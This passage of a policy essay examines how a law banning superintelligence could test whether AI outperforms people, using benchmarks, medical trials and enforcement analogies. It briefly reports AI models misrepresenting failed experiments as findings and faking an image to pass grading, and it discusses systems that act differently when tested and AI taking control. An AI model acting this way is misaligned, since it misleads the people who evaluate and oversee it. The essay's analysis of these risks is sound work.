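The failure to design useful tests is a reason to doubt that automated research will remove every weakness. Researchers improve a skill most easily when they can measure it. An AI that cannot design a good test of judgment may struggle to improve its own judgment, even if it writes excellent code. The weakness may not last, however, because people can supply the tests.

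Benchmark results can also differ from results in ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times the figure from OpenAI's data and 41 times the figure from Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight because they compare an extrapolation with two companies' own mixtures of tasks. Still, a difference this large suggests that success on well-specified tasks overstates what AI can do in a messy workplace.

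Raw benchmark scores are worse evidence of jaggedness. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra, including 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields. Hardly any individual could come close to the second score, even though it looks like a weakness next to the first. The society also notes that nobody has tested Astra on some of the abilities researchers consider part of general intelligence.

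Both sides of the dispute sometimes confuse whether a system's abilities are uneven with whether its weakest abilities exceed human level. Only the second matters for a breadth test, because a system can be better than people at every task and still be uneven. If every score of the invented system rose by 0.5, the scores would be as spread out as before, but the lowest would be 1.1 and the system would pass the all-tasks test on this list. Toner allows that AI could stay jagged and still eventually exceed people at most or all things.

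Learning on the job may matter more to that outcome than its 10% weight suggests. A system that learned from experience as well as a person does could practise running events, and perhaps visual puzzles, until it was good at them. Weak learning, scored at 0.6, may therefore be what keeps the other two scores at 0.7 and 0.9, and one advance in how AI systems learn could quickly remove all three weaknesses.

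## Cases on the line between cognitive and physical tasks

Anyone compiling a task list for the Statement's context note must first decide which tasks are cognitive. Solving an equation is clearly cognitive and laying bricks mostly isn't, but surgeons, drivers and laboratory chemists think and move at the same time. How a law treats such jobs affects how soon a system can meet a breadth test.

### How definitions of AGI dropped physical work

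In the October 2025 talk, Toner described a slide over the past few years in what people mean by AGI, from AI that can do everything a person can do to AI that can do just about all the cognitive tasks. Toner considers that a huge difference. The dated definitions below come mostly from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), who surveyed them in *Levels of AGI*. The oldest is a prediction that appears in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

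| Date | Definition or test | Does it cover physical work? |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Marvin Minsky: a machine that can read Shakespeare, grease a car and have a fight | Yes |
| 1997 | Mark Gubrud: AI usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that needs human intelligence | Probably |
| From 2001 | Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel: a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically can | No |
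| 2010 | Steve Wozniak's "coffee test": enter a stranger's home and make coffee | Yes |
| 2018 | OpenAI's Charter: outperform humans at most economically valuable work | It doesn't exclude it |
| 2022 | Gary Marcus: five tasks, one of which is cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen | Yes, in one task |

Since then, the definitions with published scoring schemes have left out physical work. Morris and colleagues did so in 2023, partly because robots lagged behind other AI, and Hendrycks and colleagues did so in 2025.

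Toner is right about the direction, but the change was less steady and started earlier. METR's summary of the term's history lists the 1997 definition, then OpenAI's, then the 2023 one, each narrower than the last. Legg and Goertzel's version, which covers only cognitive tasks, doesn't fit that sequence, since even the writings that Morris and colleagues cite for it date from 2008 and 2014. Goertzel is also associated with a physical test. MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) credits a 2012 paper by Goertzel and colleagues with suggesting the coffee test as a working definition of AGI.

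Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it was obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later of whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. If she is right, the researchers' reason for dropping physical tasks doesn't justify a legislator doing the same.

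### The remote-work test

People often call a task cognitive if someone could do it remotely, which includes a tax adviser's work but not a plumber's. The test is easy to apply and suits AI systems that work through a screen.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 real projects, most of them bought from freelancers. The projects include architectural plans, animations and data analysis, and took people 29 hours on average. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The best AI agent passed on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of the Fable 5.2 model that Mollick tested.

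Even a score of 100% would not show that AI could do all remote work. Mazeika and colleagues started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. They removed work that requires physical labour, such as local photography, but they also removed some work done entirely online. This included search-engine optimisation, because its results take time to appear, and projects that involve dealing with other people. The final set covers 23 categories. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026), Florian Brand and Greg Burnham of the research group Epoch AI reviewed this benchmark and two similar ones. They concluded that the tasks are too well defined and self-contained for high scores to imply the automation of whole digital jobs.

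The remote-work test also depends on what equipment it allows. A surgeon can operate through a robot from another room, and a pilot can fly a drone from another continent. If the test allows any equipment, surgery and flying count as cognitive tasks once the right machines exist. A statute could avoid this by limiting the test to an ordinary computer with a camera, microphone, keyboard and mouse.

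### The event planner and the senior chemist

Toner's event planner can do much of the job on a screen, but some parts, such as walking through a venue or getting to know suppliers, go better in person. Toner thinks those parts would be harder, though not impossible, for an AI confined to a computer.

The invented system scores 0.7 overall at running an event. Suppose it scores 0 on the third of the job that takes place on site, where it can do nothing, and 1.05 on the rest. It then beats the best human planner only if the law excludes the on-site work.

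The result also depends on what the human planner is allowed to do before the test. Someone who has walked through the venue may know that the service lift is too small for the stage, and so will plan better at a desk. To compare only the thinking, a tester would have to keep the planner away from the venue or give the AI system the planner's photographs and notes.

The chemist's job is harder to divide. Toner's husband does laboratory research that involves building a part, finding it doesn't quite work and building another. His adviser in Germany was a senior scientist with 40 or 50 years of laboratory experience. The adviser could have been shown the equipment over a phone and then given advice by video, which makes the advice a cognitive task under the remote-work test. But Toner finds it hard to imagine an AI giving such advice well without the same hands-on experience.

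Morris and colleagues wrote in 2023 that a system might need a body to learn enough about the world for some cognitive tasks. Toner offers this idea as a hunch. A good reply is that language models have already learned from text a great deal that people usually learn by practice. A trial could settle the question for a particular laboratory. Junior chemists with faulty apparatus would receive written advice from either a senior scientist or a model, without knowing which, and the testers would count how many in each group got the apparatus working.

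If Toner's hunch is correct, limiting a law to cognitive tasks will not exclude every task that AI does poorly because it lacks a body. Giving advice would still count as a cognitive task, and the system would still do it worse than humans.

### Surgery

A surgeon plans an operation by studying scans, weighing risks and choosing where to cut, all of which could be done remotely. The operation itself looks physical, but the surgeon still has to make decisions during it, such as whether bleeding is serious enough to change the plan.

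Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". Yet they include visual perception, reaction time and how quickly and accurately someone moves a mouse pointer. By this division, noticing a bleed on a camera image is a cognitive task but feeling that tissue is unusually hard isn't, although either could lead to the same decision.

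### Driving

Driving takes little physical skill. A computer can easily turn a wheel and press a brake, but seeing what is on the road and judging what to do is hard. Driverless taxis therefore provide unusually good evidence about a job that combines judgment with movement.

The robotaxi company Waymo had logged 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Its cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Their rate of serious-injury crashes was 95% lower. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) compares Waymo's cars with human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. It reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would typically report to the police. In Austin, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the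 sample was small.

Both comparisons leave out freeways, where Waymo did not run driverless cars during the institute's study period. Freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The human figures also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo has no equivalent crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, partly because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The evidence supports the claim that the cars "match or exceed" ordinary human performance on the city streets where they operate, but not that they outperform all humans.

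Waymo has had more trouble on freeways. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day one tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions, but it suspended freeway rides in every market. The company had already halted freeway rides in California once that year over safety problems, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

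The cars misjudged a construction zone and a police operation. As far as these accounts show, their steering and brakes were not at fault. A law that excluded driving because it is a physical task would leave out this evidence of poor judgment, along with the evidence of good judgment on city streets. Crash statistics alone would not have shown the poor judgment either.

People also do some of the thinking for the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that a car can request information from a remote worker and then accept or reject the advice. In February 2026, about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that Waymo told Senator Ed Markey it had never used remote driving. Some staff could prompt a stopped car to creep forward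 at 2 mph, but they had done so only in training.

Senator Markey's office, which questioned seven companies, called these workers' role "important and little-understood". With one worker for every 43 cars, the cars must do nearly all the routine driving alone, but the ratio doesn't measure how many of the hardest decisions depend on human advice. A regulator would need to know how many do to score the cars' judgment.

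### Three ways to draft the list

A statute could exclude every job with a substantial physical part, include those jobs in full, or include only their mental part. We can compare these rules by adding surgery and laboratory chemistry to the invented system's ten families. With no robots to control, the system scores 0.7 at running an event, 0.2 at surgery and 0.3 at laboratory chemistry. On the mental part alone, it scores 1.05, 1.2 and 0.8 respectively.

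The last column of the table shows a later version that has also overtaken people at visual puzzles and learning on the job.

| Treatment of mixed jobs | Families led now | Families led by the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | 7 of 9 (78%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Include the whole job | 7 of 12 (58%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
| Include only the mental part | 9 of 12 (75%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |

Under "most", the system qualifies whichever rule applies. If "essentially all" means 90%, the present system falls short under every rule, and the later version qualifies unless the law includes whole jobs. If the law does include them, the later version stays outside the ban, even though it already leads at nearly everything that requires only thought. It would qualify only once robots let it win at both surgery and running an event, which would bring it to 11 of 12. Slow progress in robotics would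 therefore postpone the ban for reasons unrelated to the system's intelligence.

Excluding mixed jobs makes the trigger easier to meet in this example because the system does badly at them. But a developer could use the same rule to exclude the system's strengths by arguing that biology is laboratory work and that security research on power grids involves physical equipment. The system would then lead in only five of seven families, or 71%, and the list would omit two of the system's most dangerous abilities.

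Counting only the mental part of a task seems best for a ban aimed at what AI can think up and plan, but it would require more elaborate tests. For surgery, testers could show a surgeon and the system the same camera feed and ask each what to do next. They could also supply measurements of how firm the tissue was, so that the system didn't do worse just because it couldn't touch the patient.

Some of the wording before Congress may already support this approach. In S. 2938 and the September 3 summary of the Sanders–Casar bill, "cognitive" describes the performance, not the tasks. A system must match human cognitive performance across a range of domains or tasks. Surgery is a domain, so a court could consider the surgeon's judgment and ignore the cutting. The Statement's context note instead refers to "cognitive tasks", so people could dispute whether surgery is one.

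### When an AI directs people or machines

An AI without a body can still get physical work done. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a hypothetical "powerful AI" that has no body but can give people directions, order materials, and control robots or laboratory equipment through a computer.

Whether an AI that directs human helpers has done the physical task depends on what the helpers contribute. If an experienced surgeon follows its directions and the patient recovers, the surgeon may deserve most of the credit. To separate the AI's contribution from the helpers', a tester could compare three groups of equally skilled helpers, one working without guidance, one guided by a human expert and one guided by the AI. If the helpers did as well under the AI as under the expert, the AI would have matched the expert at directing the work, though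 not at doing it by hand.

In automated laboratories, machines replace the human helpers. Toner said in October 2025 that "self-driving labs" were starting to appear and that existing robots suited certain kinds of materials research. Someone proposes a compound, machines produce and mix it as a powder or liquid, and instruments measure properties such as density or transparency. If an AI chose the compounds and ran the machines, it would be odd to deny that it had done the experiment, but this would be poor evidence that it could do laboratory work in general. Toner's husband once had a takeaway container taped to his apparatus, and a robot built to mix powders could not have devised or attached such an addition. Amodei's essay predicts that powerful AI will run laboratory equipment, but this is a forecast, not a result from a working laboratory.

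A ban meant to prevent catastrophe should depend less on whether a task is credited to the AI or to the people who carry it out than on what the AI can bring about. Amodei doubts that an AI would need a physical presence to take control, since people already do a great deal on behalf of others they have never met. A developer's argument that its system was harmless because it had no body would therefore be weak. Still, an AI that relies on people runs the risk that one of them will refuse, make a mistake or call the police, so capable robots would make the same system more dangerous.

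## Trials that compare AI with people on a single task

A regulator with a list of tasks still has to decide whether a system outperforms people at each one. Even after it chooses which people to compare the system with, "outperform" could mean doing better work on average, producing the best single result, giving more reliable answers, avoiding the worst mistakes, or working faster or more cheaply. A system can be ahead on some of these measures and behind on others.

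### An expert and a much cheaper system

Suppose the best available human expert and an AI system both check tax returns and say whether each one contains a serious error. The figures below are invented.

| Measure | Expert | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Average quality: returns judged correctly | 97% | 95% |
| Reliability: same verdict when the return comes back later | 96% | 99% |
| Best result: largest error found | $3 million | $8 million |
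| Worst error: largest error missed | $40,000 | $900,000 |
| Speed: time per return | 1 hour | 1 minute |
| Cost per return | $100 | $1 |

The AI system leads on four of the six measures, but it makes five mistakes per 100 returns and the expert makes three. The system saves $9,900 per 100 returns, so a tax office that cared only about money should prefer it unless the two extra mistakes cost more than $4,950 each on average. Missing one error of $900,000 would cancel the savings on about 9,000 returns.

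Legal wordings treat this system differently:

| Wording | Does the system qualify on this task? |
|---|---|
| "Exceed" human cognitive performance | No, if performance means accuracy |
| "Match or exceed" human cognitive performance | Only if a gap of two percentage points counts as a match |
| "Significantly outperform" all humans | No on accuracy, but yes if speed or cost counts |
| "Outperform" humans at economically valuable work | Probably, since it does nearly the same work for a hundredth of the price |

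"Cognitive performance", the phrase in S. 2938 and in the September 3 summary of the Sanders–Casar bill, most naturally means the quality of the thinking and perhaps its speed, and hardly covers price. But price matters for a ban meant to prevent catastrophe, because a low price lets an attacker make many attempts. Suppose an AI system has only a 5% chance of breaking into a computer network, and each attempt costs a hundredth of what an expert would charge. An attacker could make 100 attempts for the expert's fee. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99.4%.

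Repetition helps less when a system tends to repeat its mistakes. If the tax system's mistakes were independent, taking the majority verdict of three runs would raise its accuracy to 99.3%, well above the expert's, for $3 a return. But this system gives the same verdict 99% of the time, so the majority verdict would still contain most of its mistakes, and accuracy would stay at about 95%.

### The Swedish mammography trial

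Medical researchers have long compared two ways of doing the same task. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes the Swedish MASAI trial, in which researchers randomly divided 105,915 women in the national breast screening programme into two groups. In the first group, two radiologists read each scan, which is the standard method. In the second, AI software first sorted the scans by risk. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist then read each low- or intermediate-risk scan, two read each high-risk scan, and the software supported their decisions.

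The radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for those without it, and had 44% less reading. False alarms did not rise significantly. The final analysis, which Gommers and colleagues published in The Lancet in January 2026, covered cancers diagnosed between screenings, which the screening may have missed. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the group without AI.

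A regulator can conclude from this trial that radiologists find more cancers with AI than without it. The trial doesn't show that AI outperforms radiologists, because at least one radiologist read every scan.

Other studies tested AI alone. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, AI found 98% as many cancers as the standard reading by two radiologists, with a 95% confidence interval from 93% to 104%, as *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* also reports. This supports a claim that AI matches two radiologists at finding cancers, but not that it exceeds them. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from Europe's breast imaging society, describes a system that did better alone than 61% of 101 radiologists. It also reports that AI clearly outperformed radiologists in specially arranged reading studies but only about matched them when researchers compared it with past readings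 from ordinary screening.

The Swedish results also show why "significantly" is a risky word in a statute. To a statistician, a significant difference is one that chance alone would rarely produce, and it may be tiny. The Statement's context note presumably uses the word to mean a large difference. Suppose a law requires a lead of 25%. The AI group's lead was 29% in cancers found but only 9% in the share of cancers caught, and it had 12% fewer cancers between screenings. The confidence interval for the 29% runs from 9% to 51%, so the trial shows a real lead in cancers found but doesn't show that the lead exceeds 25%.

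The number of people in a trial can also change whether its result is statistically significant. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives an interim result for the first 80,033 women of 6.1 cancers detected per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, but the later result, from more women, easily met it.

Regulators could borrow medical researchers' distinction between superiority trials, which test whether one method is better than another, and non-inferiority trials, which test whether it is no worse by more than a margin set in advance. A superiority trial suits a law that uses the word "exceed", and a non-inferiority trial suits one that uses "match". *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* describes the comparison of cancers diagnosed between screenings as a non-inferiority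 design, so the lack of a significant improvement doesn't count against the AI.

Without a margin, the size of the test could determine whether the ban applies. A tester would need about 1,500 tax returns for each side to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 95% and 97%. With 100 returns each, the tester would miss the gap about nine times in ten. If the law treated any statistically insignificant gap as a match, such a small test would usually bring the system under the ban. If the prosecutor instead had to prove a statistically significant lead, a small test would protect systems that really were better than people from the ban.

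### Fifty physics calculations

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems alone. The researchers collected 50 unpublished research problems from physicists, asking for ones with answers that are easy to check but hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and specialists in neighbouring fields considerably longer. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed its conditions, for example from five dimensions to four.

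OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web search, at an average cost of $2.33 a problem, and 46 without it. The one problem it missed in both conditions was to find an equation that would produce a given curve, and none of the other four systems solved it either.

The researchers had initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they checked with the physicists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the physicists' own solutions, and Astra's answers were right in every case. This method catches an expert's mistake only when the AI disagrees. If Astra and the expert had made the same mistake, the answer would have counted as correct.

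The study had no human contestants. Chandra and colleagues doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the problems, and conclude that the best systems match world experts at calculation even within the experts' specialities. This conclusion is more convincing because the experts' solutions contained errors, even though the experts had chosen the problems and some had used AI to help solve them. On this evidence, a regulator could reasonably find that Astra matches specialists at well-defined calculations in theoretical physics and covers more fields than any one of them.

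That finding would not extend to all of theoretical physics, because physicists also have to build theories and decide which questions are worth asking. Chandra and colleagues report, from experience rather than measurement, that current systems are poor at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when one is too hard, and that they tend to propose problems about dull details. A law that lists "physics" as one domain would need to specify how much of it consists of calculation.

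Fifty problems are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample of such calculations, a score of 49 would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 89% to almost 100%. Each system made only one full run under each condition, so the study does not measure how often Astra would succeed on repeated attempts at the same problem.

Chandra and colleagues found none of the answers in public, but they could not rule out a leak because some of the experts had used AI tools to work on the problems. A court could reduce this risk by having experts change the conditions of each problem after the developer finishes training the system.

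### Broken tests and repeated attempts

Faulty answer keys are common enough to change a trial's result. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists re-examine AI answers marked wrong on six widely used physics tests. On the three tests drawn from existing exercises and examinations, the physicists blamed the question, the answer key or the grading program in 148 of 152 cases and the AI in four. In one case, a grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.

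On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after physicists dropped flawed questions. That increase probably overstates the effect of the errors, because the physicists reviewed only questions that Sol had got wrong on every attempt. They would have missed flawed questions on which Sol had received credit by luck. They used the same method on the three tests drawn from existing exercises. A court should require experts to check a random sample of the answers marked right as well as those marked wrong.

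The 78.7% is an average over four attempts at each question, and Sol got 91.4% of the questions right at least once. The higher figure matters when someone can easily recognise a correct answer, as a hacker can by trying a password. If nobody can tell which answer is right, the average is more relevant. The task-length estimates by Kinniment and colleagues at METR use a 50% success rate, so they don't show what a model can do reliably.

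The software around a model also affects its results. Claude Opus 5.5 solved one of the problems in *TheoPhysEval* without web access but produced no valid answer with it, because it kept reaching its output length limit. On ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9% depending on the setup, according to EconoTimes (2026). A statute that doesn't specify the setup would let each side choose the one that favors its case.

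### Blind comparisons of professional work

Most office work has no answer key, so testers have to ask people which of two versions is better. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026) based its tests on the work of professionals in 44 occupations, who had 14 years of experience on average. Experts compared AI and human versions without knowing which was which, and rated one as better than, as good as or worse than the other (Transformer, *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*).

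In the first results, from September 2025, the experts rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the professionals' on 47.6% of 220 tasks. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) added that the leading models worked roughly a hundred times faster. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025), a review of the benchmark, reported that the best result had reached 70.9% by December 2025. That figure is old by the standards of AI, but OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra.

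A score that combines wins and ties suits a law worded "match or exceed" but can mislead under one worded "exceed". A system that won 20% of comparisons, tied 50.9% and lost 29.1% would score 70.9%, even though the professionals beat it more often than it beat them. A system that tied every time would score 100% without outperforming anyone. A regulator applying "exceed" would need separate counts of wins, ties and losses for each occupation.

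Hiding whether a person or an AI did the work doesn't remove every source of bias. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons when the product was plain text, but 48% when it was a slide presentation. The slide tasks may have suited the model better, or attractive slides may have impressed the graders. Testers could separate the two explanations by putting the person's and the AI's work into the same plain format and asking a second group of experts to compare them.

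### A test that AI failed

AI systems do worse when the work is less tidy. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six AI models tasks that staff at their organisation, Epoch AI, regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research. They marked the results against the standards they apply to employees. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if a person had submitted it.

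One of Astra's mistakes shows why the worst errors should be measured separately. It ran a small experiment on other AI models but set their output limits so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as an important discovery about the models. A reader who didn't check the setup would have drawn a false conclusion, which is worse than no result.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, and none of them met the employee standard either.

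These results support the conclusion that the best public models of late 2026 cannot do this work at Epoch without human correction. They are weaker evidence about how AI compares with people in general, because many competent professionals who had never worked at Epoch might also fail to meet its standard at first. The choice of tasks also makes AI look weaker over time. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. That suits a test meant to track what AI still can't do, but a legal test has to keep the tasks that AI has mastered, or no system could ever pass.

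### Who judges, and what a success costs

Human experts are slow and expensive judges, so testers would like to use AI instead. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for its Remote Labor Index, which compares AI work with that of paid freelancers, and adjusted it until its verdicts on older models agreed with those of human judges. But it accepted far too many projects from newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while human judges accepted 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that was missing from its 3D model. A judge could notice this only by opening the 3D model in professional software, which AI models are still weak at using.

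The automated judge ranked the models in the right order, so it could help a regulator decide which systems to examine first. The regulator could not safely rely on it to determine whether a system had crossed a legal threshold.

AI systems will eventually produce work so good that human judges mistake it for an error. This nearly happened with some of Astra's physics answers. Where possible, testers should therefore judge the work by its results. In the Swedish trial, biopsies and later diagnoses showed which women had cancer, so nobody had to decide which group of radiologists had reasoned better. For work without such outcomes, testers could show the judges each side's criticisms of the other's answer and give them time to check.

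The Remote Labor Index also shows how a low price per attempt can mislead. Its 240 projects were worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The centre allowed Claude Fable 5 to spend up to $150 on each project, but human judges accepted only 15.8% of its projects. If Fable had always spent the full amount, each accepted project would have cost about $950, not counting the cost of checking the work. The true figure was probably lower, since the centre chose a limit that most projects would not reach.

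### A minimum specification

Nobody designed these trials for use in court, and existing AI tests often leave out what a court would need. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, note that tests of AI agents often ignore differences in cost and seldom detect systems that take shortcuts to a better score. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* proposes some remedies, including fixed rules for counting costs and stored records that let others repeat a test. A comparison that could support a criminal charge, or clear a developer of one, should meet at least these conditions:

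1. The regulator names the human comparison group in advance, such as 20 specialists with five years' experience, and gives them the same tasks as the system.
2. The system works alone, or the testers record all the human help it receives.
3. The regulator chooses one main measure before the test and reports the others separately. It also sets a margin, which is the largest shortfall that counts as a "match" or the smallest lead that counts as "exceeding".
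4. The test has enough tasks for the whole 95% confidence interval to fall on one side of the margin. If several tasks depend on the same early step, they count as one.
5. Experts write or alter the tasks after the system's training ends, and keep them secret until the test is over.
6. The regulator tests the system with the best software and tools available, and publishes the limits on time and spending for both sides.
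7. The system attempts each task several times. The testers report its average, and count its best attempt only if they also show how a user could have picked it out.
8. Judges don't know who did the work. Independent experts check disputed answers and a random sample of undisputed ones, and the testers use real outcomes instead of opinions wherever they can.
9. The testers keep the exact version of the system, its settings and a full record of every attempt, so that an expert for the other side can repeat the test.

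## Enforcement records on products built to stay below legal limits

A developer has a reason to keep one score low even when the test is well run. The later version of the hypothetical system leads in nine of ten task families, so a ban that starts at 90% covers it, but the ban would no longer apply if the developer let one more family fall below human level. Companies in other industries have kept their products just as close to legal limits. The US government has handled some of these cases better than others, and its record suggests how a ban could treat a weakness that a developer deliberately leaves in place.

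### AI chips designed for the Chinese market

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The restrictions depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. CSET, the Georgetown research group where Toner works, says Nvidia legally designed chips for China that stayed below this speed limit. The trade publication Export Compliance Daily identifies them as the A800 and H800.

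The slower connection was a weakness, but it seems to have mattered little. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) reported that some unrestricted chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The bureau dropped the connection limit and added one on performance density, which is a chip's processing score divided by its area in square millimetres.

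Under the new rule, a data-centre chip needed a licence for China if its processing score was at least 4,800, or if its score was at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. A chip with a score of 4,000 and an area of 600 square millimetres had a density of about 6.7 (4,000 divided by 600), so it needed a licence even though its score was below 4,800. Without the density limit, a buyer could have matched one restricted chip by combining several smaller ones.

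The lower limit alone would also have caught gaming chips, so officials added a test of purpose. The rule exempts a chip that scores below 4,800 if its maker has not "designed or marketed" it for data centres. According to CSET, officials would look at the maker's advertising and at features that only data centres need. An AI regulator could use similar evidence. For example, a company that advertised its system as a replacement for an entire research department would struggle to argue in court that the system was a narrow tool.

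The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) says that exporters must notify the government before shipping China some chips that fall just below the limit. Officials then have 25 days to decide whether the sale needs a full licence. A ban on superintelligence could likewise require notice from any developer whose system comes within one or two task families of the threshold.

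According to CSET, the Biden administration expected to need to update the rules every year to keep up with AI. But this leaves a gap before each update. CSET expected Chinese companies to rely on chips they had already imported, and noted that the 2023 update still let them rent restricted chips from many foreign cloud providers. Annual updates would be riskier for a ban on superintelligence, because anyone who downloaded a model during the gap could keep copying it, and one copy might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

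### Gun kits that buyers finish at home

A 1968 US law defines a firearm to include any weapon that "may readily be converted" to shoot. Companies later sold kits of parts that people could turn into working guns at home. Some sellers argued that the kits were not firearms and sold them without serial numbers or background checks. Police asked the federal government to trace about 1,600 of these "ghost guns" in 2017 and more than 19,000 in 2021.

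In 2022 ATF, the federal firearms agency, applied federal gun law to kits that buyers could readily complete. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 7–2 to reject manufacturers' and hobbyists' argument that the law could never cover a kit, however easy it was to assemble. The Court considered a kit called "Buy Build Shoot". Someone who had never seen the kit before used it to make a pistol in 21 minutes, with common tools and YouTube videos.

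The justices compared that effort with an example in the law. The 1968 definition mentions starter guns, which fire blanks at sporting events and have a blocked barrel. A person with no special knowledge can convert one to fire live ammunition in less than an hour. Congress considered that easy enough for a starter gun to count as a firearm, so the justices reasoned that a kit requiring no more time, skill or equipment had to count too.

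An AI law could include a similar yardstick by stating, for example, that connecting a model to a web browser is an easy modification. A court could then treat any change that took no more effort as easy too.

The decision left harder cases open. The justices compared them to removing grains from a heap of sand, since at some point a kit needs so much work that nobody would call it a weapon. Despite this uncertainty, they refused to read the law narrowly under the rule of lenity, because it clearly covered some kits. ATF points out that courts have repeatedly rejected claims that the word "readily" in the legal definition of a machine gun is too vague. So a ban based on ease of modification could probably survive in court, at least if it gave judges a standard for measuring ease.

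### Diesel cars that recognised the test

Unlike Nvidia's chips, which complied with the rules of the time, Volkswagen's diesel cars met US emissions standards only during testing. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* (January 2017), the company sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. Its engineers could not design an engine that met the standards and attracted enough customers, so they wrote software that recognised the official test by its driving pattern, which the government had published. At other times the software weakened the emission controls, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

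Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. Volkswagen employees then misled regulators for more than 18 months. According to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy*, the company pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay a $2.8 billion penalty. In a separate civil settlement, it agreed to test its cars on the road with the kind of portable equipment the researchers had used.

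AI systems can also behave differently when they recognise a test, which is one reason to keep the tasks secret and why regulators should look at how a system performs in ordinary use. Suppose the invented system scores 0.7 at running an event in the official test, but companies that use it keep putting on conferences as good as the best human planners' conferences. Their records would be good evidence that the official score was too low, whatever the reason.

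### Drugs that differ slightly from banned ones

Chemists can slightly alter a banned drug and sell the result as a new one that no law mentions. Congress responded in 1986 with a law described in the Congressional Research Service's *Class-Wide Scheduling of Fentanyl-Related Substances (FRS)* (2025). The law treats a substance like the most tightly controlled drugs if it is intended for human consumption, has a chemical structure substantially similar to a controlled drug's, and has a similar effect on the nervous system.

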